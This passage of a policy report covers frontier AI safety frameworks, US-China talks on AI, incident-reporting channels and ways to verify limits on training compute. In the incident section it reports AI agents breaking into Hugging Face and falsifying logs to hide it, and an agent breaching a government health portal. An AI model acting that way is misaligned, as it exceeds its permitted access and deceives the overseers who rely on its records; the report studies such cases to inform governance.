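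The publication promise is the easy one to check, because anyone can see whether a company has put a framework on its website. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks from the twenty signatories by March 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week or so before the deadline, which is good evidence that the promise made a difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise did not prompt those. METR's list did not include Mistral in France, IBM, or the Chinese signatories Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

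Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline only nominally, by posting a draft that applied to models not yet in development. It promised a final version within three months. In May 2025 the Midas Project, an American watchdog that tracks the Seoul commitments, pointed out that xAI had missed this second deadline. xAI published the final version in August. The commitments provided for no formal penalty, but embarrassment may have led xAI to publish sooner than it otherwise would have.

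The frameworks' content matters more than their number. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French research group, graded the twelve on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice of each of the others would still have scored only 52%. The criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are unsurprising in such a new field. More worryingly, few companies said in measurable terms what level of risk would make them stop. This had been the central promise at Seoul, and it is hard to break if the threshold is vague.

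A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much room this leaves. Google released the model in March 2025 and published a full technical report only about a month later. That August, sixty British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which included being open about how outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risk. Google said it was honouring its commitments and told *Time* that it had given the model to the British government's institute, but only after the release. Both sides could claim to be right because the Seoul text did not clearly require government testing before release, whereas the Standing Consultative Commission had at least been able to compare an accusation with an exact limit.

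The number of companies taking part has hardly changed since the deadline. METR's review in December 2025 again covered twelve. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which succeeds the one commissioned at Bletchley, also found that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks during 2025, and that there was limited evidence of how well such measures work in practice. The trackers rely on what companies publish, so they can't see whether a laboratory ran the tests it described or quietly went ahead after a bad result.

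Legislators have since turned part of the promise into law. In September 2025 California passed an act, effective January 2026, that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to a million dollars. The European Union's AI Act has imposed related duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025. Legislators could require what leading companies already said they did under their voluntary frameworks, which made these laws easier to write and harder for those companies to oppose. But California and the EU can fine a company or demand its records, and no summit has given one government that power over another government's laboratories.

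## The US-China dialogue on AI

The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models, have also held direct talks. Their officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not meet on the subject again for 28 months. Since September 2026 the two governments have announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have not published rules for either.

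### Geneva and Lima in 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the Geneva talks at their November 2023 meeting in California. White House and State Department officials attended for the United States, and the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese delegation. The American account published afterwards mentioned concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese account included a protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry and support for the United Nations as the main forum for governing the technology. The two sides did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

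Biden and Xi agreed on something more specific in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The promise was easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a computer, and outsiders could not verify compliance. But a government that changed its mind would have to contradict its own published account. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

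### A dialogue run by trade negotiators

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Their governments described its purpose differently from the start. China's foreign ministry spoke of making AI serve the whole international community. According to TAG24, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

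The talks took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations the weekend before Xi visited Washington. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led them, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI, a description that ignored the Geneva meeting. Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal channel with an emergency hotline. They wanted a shared understanding of risks such as runaway AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (2026).

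Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents, so they can settle matters that the diplomats in Geneva could not. But they also bargain over tariffs, and a trade dispute could easily stop their AI talks. The American and Soviet navies kept up their annual reviews even when relations were poor, partly because naval officers ran them. According to a Chinese government complaint quoted in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (2026), Bessent's department has also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups that it accuses of stealing trade secrets.

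### What the two governments announced

Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, after the visit had ended, and China published eight points of consensus the next day.

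The table compares what each side has said about AI after each important meeting.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Discussion of AI safety; concern about Chinese misuse | Discussion of risks and opportunities; protest against American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments |
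| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, meeting next by November; a channel for incidents | The same, with the next round in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | According to Bessent, humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

The American and Chinese texts from September nearly match on the dialogue and the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, gives the American version, and *Urgent* (2026), a short dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the Chinese one. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for AI of any capability, while the Chinese text kept "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry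 said it respected the American wording, but the ministry did not adopt it. The name matters little, but Washington had reported an agreement that Beijing would not confirm.

The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. A Chinese spokesman called it an "important pathway" for global governance and said the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump said at Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, the American government broadcaster. He may accept an understanding with China alone while rejecting an international body, but the Chinese government wants such an understanding to help build an international body.

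### Human control after Shenzhen

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was talking about AI in general and did not mention weapons.

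Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Beijing's account, which Global Times (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This account presents human control as Xi's proposal, not an agreement, and does not connect it to military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement.

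Bessent stated the rule in two ways during the same interview. One version requires human involvement in any military decision. Under that rule, a sailor would have to approve a shot before a ship's gun could fire at an incoming missile, but both navies have guns designed to fire automatically because a sailor might be too slow. The other version is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An army could follow that rule by having a general order the attack and then letting thousands of drones choose their own targets. Xi's wording is looser still, since an officer who can switch off a drone arguably has it under control.

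The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has answered this question or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The difference between the two accounts matters because nothing else holds either government to the rule. Without verification, a government keeps to a principle mainly to avoid the embarrassment of breaking it, and breaking a promise that only the other side reported causes little embarrassment. India had this problem in 1990, when an American envoy reported a Pakistani promise about training camps and Pakistan denied making it. If a Chinese drone attacked a ship without human approval, Beijing could truthfully say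 it had never published a commitment against this.

Believing in the agreement could also be dangerous. If a software fault caused the attack, an American commander who relied on Bessent's account might conclude that a Chinese officer had ordered it, and retaliate for an accident.

For now the military agreement is best treated as an American report of a conversation, because Beijing has not confirmed it. Beijing has confirmed a similar understanding before, when both governments put the narrower promise about nuclear weapons in writing in 2024. Its silence this time does not prove that Xi refused, since official accounts omit a good deal and China had already told a United Nations weapons conference in 2021 that humans should stay in control of weapons.

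Trump has added to the confusion. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), when he announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, he also said that "whoever wins SI wins". His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. The command would not necessarily conflict with an agreement about "major" operations, because nobody has said which operations are major.

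### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the next round of the AI dialogue took place. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, again within the trade talks. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described it as due that month. By early December there was no firm public confirmation that the meeting had happened, and neither side was known to have published a result. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. The Shenzhen summit might even have served as the next round, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue.

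The leaders agreed at Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Sky News Arabia (2026) reported that they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. But on 1 December China's commerce ministry said American rules on chips and computing power, and the sanctions on AI companies, departed from the leaders' consensus.

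### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement but also the least developed. By the Shenzhen summit, the two sides had agreed in principle to explore how to notify each other of serious incidents, but it remained unclear what the system would cover and how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

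Two cases from the summer of 2026 show why the trigger is hard to define. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies both ideas to the two cases and an imagined one.

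| Trigger | Hugging Face | Australian portal | American agents enter a Chinese hospital's network but do no damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in either country | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Probably not | No |

Triolo's trigger would require Washington to tell Beijing about one American company's software breaking into another American company. American officials would probably resist, even though Chinese laboratories, which also publish their models on Hugging Face, would have had good reason to want a warning. The trigger would not cover the Australian breach because the victim was in a third country. Chan's version would not cover the hospital case until something broke, although a call would do the most good before then.

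A deadline would be no easier to set. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A government that had to give notice within 24 hours of such a break-in would not yet know it had anything to report. If the 24 hours started when the company found out, the notice would arrive about ten days after the agents first got in. The victim's government may well know first, so it needs the right to ask questions as well as receive notices. The European query procedure gave states that right, but Russia answered their queries with denials.

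Each government also has to hear about an incident from its own companies before it can tell the other. Triolo pointed out that this requires domestic reporting systems. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days. That is too slow for a crisis, and the reports do not go directly to the federal government. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require many network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but they mainly cover attacks on networks rather than a laboratory losing control of a model.

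Triolo suggested that technical staff at AI safety institutes or new regulators answer the channel. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Technicians could handle most reports and pass the most serious ones up to the leaders. But the two militaries are building a separate crisis line, so if an AI agent entered a military network, officials would first have to decide which line to use.

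A notice raises the same problem that Coe and Vaynman found in weapons inspections. To help the victim, it would have to describe how the agents got in and what they could do, which would also reveal to a rival weaknesses in American networks or the abilities of an unreleased model. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how it protects sensitive information. The government could first send a much shorter message, saying only that a company's agents had entered a certain network, that the government had not ordered this and that the company was stopping them. President Johnson's 1967 message about the *Liberty* was useful with little more detail.

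A government that received a call about an AI incident would still have to believe it. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents entered sensitive infrastructure in the United States or China, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the call alone would not be convincing. Johnson's message concerned aircraft that the Soviet navy could watch. In an AI incident, the natural evidence would be computer logs, the kind of record that the agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify.

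Some people close to the talks know about these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published an agenda for November, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, based partly on conversations with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. It says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. Agreement on these points would make the announced channel a confidence-building measure. The consequences for failing to report would be the hardest to agree on, because the Cold War hotlines carried no penalty for staying silent.

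### What the scientists recommended

American and Chinese experts began unofficial (Track 2) talks on AI before their governments began official ones. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advised organisers to hold unofficial talks in neutral places such as Singapore, keep individual remarks confidential and treat the meetings as joint research rather than negotiation. It also suggested avoiding military uses of AI, since participants would probably see these as a contest. Possible subjects included licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, tracking of large computing clusters, and better monitoring of incidents.

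Guest and colleagues recognised that such meetings could do harm by spreading technical knowledge or damaging the reputations of people who seem too friendly with a rival. They also expected the Chinese participants to have closer links to their government than the Americans, on average. Those links could help ideas reach officials in Beijing but also limit what the participants feel free to say.

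The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, started in Britain in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing the following March, scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao proposed red lines. They said, for example, that no AI system should help design weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, the group called for an international body to coordinate national safety authorities and for governments to require developers to register their models. In Shanghai in July 2025, it asked governments to set red lines whose observance others could verify.

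Officials have taken up at most the milder suggestions. The 2026 dialogue covers incidents and perhaps safety testing, both of which Guest and colleagues had listed, but neither government has accepted any of the red lines as a limit on its laboratories. The incident channel is also hard to credit to the scientists, because the break-ins that summer gave officials an obvious reason to want one.

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is a better candidate for Track 2 influence. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing had discussed military AI since 2019, including its dangers for nuclear command. But the Pentagon had already adopted the main American contribution, the principle of human control, for its own nuclear forces in 2022, so American officials could propose it to China without the experts' help. Yuyuan Tantian did consult Track 2 participants for its article, which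 shows that their views reach people close to the Chinese state. No published document yet connects such a conversation to a decision as directly as Yakovlev's memorandum to Gorbachev did in 1987.

### Habits of contact and chip controls

Supporters of the official dialogue do not expect it to produce limits soon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. The September summit produced no breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a realistic first goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Such exchanges could be useful even without trust. If American testers found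 a better way to detect a dangerous ability in a model, Chinese regulators could use it without relying on any American promise.

The record of hotlines partly supports this case. American and Soviet naval officers could handle serious incidents after years of meetings and with rules they all knew. The AI dialogue so far looks more like the US-China maritime agreement, which had no such rules and did not help after the Hainan collision of 2001. There have been only two confirmed official meetings on AI in more than two years, under different leadership, which is not enough to establish a routine.

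Critics have reason to doubt that the talks restrain anyone. On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners signed a pact to protect the technology and supply chains behind AI. The pact does not name China, but a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "forming exclusive groupings" (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures the next day.

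The export controls did not end the dialogue, since Xi and Trump still met two days later. A country can restrict a rival's technology while talking to it. The United States kept trying to slow Soviet military technology while its admirals discussed searchlights and safe distances with the Soviet navy. The controls are stronger evidence against a future agreement on limits than against dialogue, because Washington is trying to preserve a lead that Beijing is trying to close. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, but he thought dialogue could still build confidence.

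Trump made the same point more bluntly when he said that the winner of the AI race wins everything. In the repeated games described earlier, restraint makes sense for a government that expects a decisive prize only if violations are almost certain to be detected. If Trump believes what he said, no number of meetings would persuade him to accept a limit he could not check. He and Xi could still share an interest in not mistaking a runaway program for an attack. Their rivalry may even strengthen that interest, because a government that already suspects the other is more likely to misread an accident.

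Little evidence suggests that the dialogue has displaced a verified agreement. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thought Trump was willing to talk because Trump felt sure the United States was ahead. If so, the dialogue could lose American support as China catches up, when the danger of a misunderstanding might be greater. The dialogue will face an earlier test because it is part of the trade negotiations. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it lapses, either government could stop the AI talks in protest, at little loss to itself.

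## Proposed measures for AI and what could be verified

Washington and Beijing have many proposals to draw on if they want their dialogue to achieve more. Researchers have listed confidence-building measures for AI, mostly for armies, while engineers have studied how to verify commitments about AI, mostly in data centres. Because the two groups have worked on different problems, the measures that governments accept most easily can rarely be verified.

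### The main proposals

*AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, has the broadest list of proposed measures. It includes unofficial talks, talks between armed forces, a code of conduct and more openness about how armies test AI. The most concrete proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Soviet-American naval agreement of 1972. Horowitz and Scharre doubted that a drone could improvise as a captain can when told to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. If states agreed on rules for drones, rivals would know what to expect and could see whether a drone followed the rules, even though they couldn't read its code.

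They also warned that some of these measures could strengthen rivals. If one army teaches others how to test AI properly, its rivals may end up with more reliable weapons. The army would have to decide whether it feared those weapons more than unreliable ones that might start a war by accident.

In 2023 OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The proceedings (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recommend crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards (published descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails), labels on AI-generated content, table-top exercises, shared tests, and joint red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies could carry out many of these measures themselves. Shoker and colleagues also argue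 that safety research is largely separate from performance research, so rivals could share their safety research while keeping their performance research private. Horowitz and Scharre's warning suggests that the two are harder to separate for weapons, because an army that finds a fault in a weapon can also fix it.

Two other studies focus more on how governments might reach agreement. Puscas's framework for UNIDIR, based on a workshop and surveys of governments, covers the purpose and format of possible measures. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, published by SIPRI, Romansky (2025) draws on the European Union's AI Act. She recommends turning general principles into practical steps according to risk, involving companies and other outsiders, and setting up an oversight body that gathers information. But the Act does not cover military uses,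 and no regulator has power over the world's armies.

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) assumes that states will not let foreigners inspect their military software, so he draws on the parts of the Vienna Document that concern plans, equipment and accidents. Governments would exchange their budgets and doctrines for military AI, explain dangerous incidents, keep a shared record of them and demonstrate new weapons that use AI. An army could show an armoured vehicle crossing a field on its own without revealing its steering software. If a drone's navigation failed and it crossed a border, the owner could quickly tell the neighbour that it had malfunctioned. But the host of a demonstration would choose what to show, and a government with something to hide could explain as little as Russia did to Ukraine in 2021 and 2022.

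The table sorts the main measures by the six steps from talk to verified limits.

| Step | Proposed for AI | Adopted by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Unofficial meetings, military dialogues, doctrine seminars, table-top exercises | Unofficial meetings; a US-China dialogue on AI in general |
| Declared principle | Code of conduct, public commitment to testing | The US-led Political Declaration; the US-China statement on nuclear weapons |
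| Notification | Hotlines, incident reports, system cards, military AI plans and budgets | A US-China incident channel without published rules; companies' system cards |
| Observation | Demonstrations of weapons that use AI, joint red-teaming | Joint tests of models by friendly countries' institutes |
| Inspection with no right of refusal | None | None |
| Verified limit | Rules of conduct and off-limits areas for autonomous vehicles, which rivals could observe | None |

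The researchers probably deserve little credit for most of the measures that governments and companies have adopted. OpenAI, for example, published a system card for GPT-4 five months before the workshop's proceedings appeared. The most likely exception is the 2023 Political Declaration, which resembles the code of conduct that Horowitz and Scharre had suggested. By the time it was issued, Horowitz had joined the Pentagon, where he worked on policy for autonomous weapons.

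The autonomous incidents agreement is the most promising idea that governments have not taken up. Like the 1972 agreement, it could work without inspectors. Horowitz and Scharre cite a precedent on the disputed border between China and India, where agreements of 1996 and 2005 discourage the use of firearms. These did not prevent the fighting of 2020, but both sides generally avoided firearms, which probably kept the death toll down. An autonomous incidents agreement would not help with attacks that nobody sees, or with establishing whether a human approved an attack.

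### Why training is easier to check than military use

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification depends on physical measurement. Inspectors could distinguish two outwardly identical Soviet missiles by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. An inspector would have no comparable way to tell whether a drone needs a human's approval before it fires. Even if the inspector read the software and found that it asked for approval, the army could load a different version the next day. According to Lawfare, lying is easier when a technology offers "scant evidence of planned wrongdoing".

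Training a large model leaves much more evidence, because it takes thousands of specialised chips running for days or months. Engineers measure the work in arithmetic operations. They calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed it achieves, and the running time (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach two totals. Sizes are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, each performing 10^15 operations a second.

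| Chips | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 1.2 days | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 116 days | 32 years |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lower total as a ceiling in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. California's 2025 act uses the higher total as its threshold for the most advanced models.

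A promise about training does not cover how people use the finished model, since the same model could answer a student's questions or help an officer choose targets. It also leaves out improvements people make to the model after its main training run, unless its terms include them.

### What evidence there could be

Sales records and cloud companies' accounts can show who owns chips and how much work a customer has done with them. Chips are easier to trace because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones and three companies make the special memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch matched only 15% of the chips to specific facilities, though it looked only for large sites that it could confirm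 from public sources.

These records are already good enough for rough estimates, but they have gaps that a determined government could exploit. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, which would then have to pool their figures to calculate its total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies report to the US government twice a year. At the speeds in the table, a cluster of 100,000 chips could pass 10^26 operations and finish its work months before anyone read the report.

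Governments and private groups already use satellites to find large data centres by their cooling equipment and power lines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 chips, well below that level, would need three years to reach 10^26 operations but less than two weeks to reach 10^24. Satellites therefore suit a high compute threshold much better than a low one. Electricity data can help with suspicious sites, and Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, which use enough power to disguise a data centre. Neither satellite images nor power readings can easily show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions.

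Reporting built into the hardware could in principle settle that question. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a second processor, attached to each AI chip, that would certify what the chip had done and enforce agreed rules. Neither side would trust a processor that the other had built alone, so each could supply its own, and the device would lock if the two processors gave conflicting results.

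Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand and a saboteur had planted 1,000 altered devices, they would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10%. A spy who wanted to copy a powerful model out of the system might need only one altered device.

This equipment is not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the mechanisms that international proposals depend on "do not yet exist at governance grade". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on the cable between a data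 centre and the outside world. That would provide raw evidence without a processor that both sides had to trust, though someone would still have to work out from it what the chips had been doing.

Inspections need the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart say foreign inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Inspectors could also divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers to users but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a big model across groups. This would probably take only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The obstacle is getting governments to grant access, and inspectors can visit only sites they know about.

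Whistleblowers can reveal secret data centres. Such a site needs researchers, technicians and cooling engineers, and any of them might talk, as Pasechnik did about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher and colleagues propose giving whistleblowers legal protection and asylum abroad. This method needs no new technology, but nobody can plan when a whistleblower will come forward, and an informant may be mistaken or lying. A lack of reports is weak evidence that no secret data centre exists, because a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely.

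Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first measure to fail as models need less computing power. They think governments could still monitor known sites and track new chips. That may be too optimistic, because their analysis leaves out law, commercial objections and sovereignty, the usual reasons governments refuse inspectors.

### An example: notice of large training runs

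Suppose the United States and China agreed to tell each other about training runs of more than 10^26 operations. They might begin with a voluntary statement that each would share information about exceptionally large runs when it thought this useful. Because each country would decide what to share, neither would reveal anything it wanted to keep secret or be able to break the promise. The main benefit would be that each government would have to find out what its own companies were training.

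A fixed notice requirement would be more demanding. Each government might have to announce any very large training run 30 days ahead, giving the site, the number of chips and the expected length. If a very large model then appeared without notice, its government would have broken a specific promise. The wording would have to stop companies from splitting one large run into two smaller ones, as Russia split its exercises to stay below the Vienna Document's thresholds. California's act counts later work on the same model towards the total, and the notice requirement could do the same. Companies would dislike telling a foreign rival when their next model was coming and how big it would be. The other government would also still be relying on what it was told.

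The receiving government could then compare the notices with its own evidence, and satellites could expose some false ones. If an American notice described 50,000 chips running for 24 days, Chinese satellites could look for a site with about 50 megawatts of power. If the site had room for only 5,000 chips, the same work would take nearly eight months, so the notice would have to be false. Satellites could not show whether a large data centre that never appeared in a notice was training secretly or serving customers, because both would look much the same from above. Checking this way reveals little about the country under observation, but a government that makes an accusation may reveal how much its satellites and spies can see.

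With a right of inspection, foreign officials could visit the data centre that they had received no notice about. They could count its chips, fit the slow connections to groups of chips that supposedly only served customers, and repeat a sample of its recorded work on a computer that both sides trusted. Inspection is the first of these measures that would let a government check whether the other side had left anything unreported, as well as whether its notices were accurate. It would also reveal the most about the other side, including the site's layout and security and perhaps details of the models. An honest government might therefore refuse, for the reasons that Coe and Vaynman gave. The slow connections would be the easiest part to accept because, like the sensor at the Soviet missile plant, they would help verify one fact and reveal little else.

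Both governments could still train models of any size if they only had to give notice of training runs. The same inspections could be used to verify a ceiling, but they would need a much higher chance of detecting violations. By the detection formula, a moderate chance may deter a government from hiding a permitted run, but not from breaking a ceiling if that could give it a decisive lead.

### Whether to begin with declarations, limits or tools

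Scher and colleagues describe a similar path, which they call a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. They would then add secure lines, confidential yearly reports and notices of training runs, and later verified limits. The best support for this path comes from the European troop talks, which stalled over the starting numbers. Declarations of chips and data centres would give later inspectors a starting count to check.

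The last step on this gradual path would be a large one, however. Scher and colleagues want to ban training above 10^24 operations, and they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that much. Their draft would also let states sabotage a violator's data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. To give notice, a laboratory only has to fill in a form, whereas this ban would stop it from training anything larger than models that are already public. That would still be a large concession after years of accurate notices. The gradual path looks more plausible if it leads to a modest limit, such as a ceiling well above what either country currently plans.

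Fujimoto and Benz doubt that any such path can keep up with AI. They note that nuclear weapons developed over decades, whereas AI may have changed before negotiators finish. They think it may be too early for arms control and that confidence-building measures are a useful alternative. The twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons support their concern. But a treaty can set a procedure for revising its numerical limits later. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could revise definitions and methods, subject to a veto by a council led by the United States and China. Governments would also review the whole agreement every three years. In addition, chips and power stations change more slowly than software.

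If better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the computing power, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, but small hidden sites become a serious threat at that level. Rapid progress is therefore a reason to agree on limits sooner, while the necessary data centres are still large, as Scher and colleagues also argue. It is a weaker reason to settle for confidence-building measures, which would only postpone the problem.

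Scher and Thiergart put more weight on verification tools. They argue that effective verification could be "a catalyst for international agreements" and that most methods need years of research, so the work should start before governments want a treaty. Coe and Vaynman's theory supports this view, since verification methods that reveal less would make more agreements possible.

The best reply is that engineers need to know what they are supposed to verify, as the negotiators who chose the missile plant sensor did. Some verification tools also require dialogue first. To design a processor jointly, American and Chinese engineers would have to explain every choice to each other in enough detail to rule out a hidden weakness, and they could hardly do that if their governments were not talking.

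Governments could begin declarations and research at the same time, and the first stage of the draft by Scher and colleagues includes both. Research on hardware is more urgent. The 20 million chips already in use have no processor that rival governments both trust. Unless engineers find a way to add one to chips already sold, inspectors would have to find and count those chips themselves, and every new chip sold without one adds to the total.
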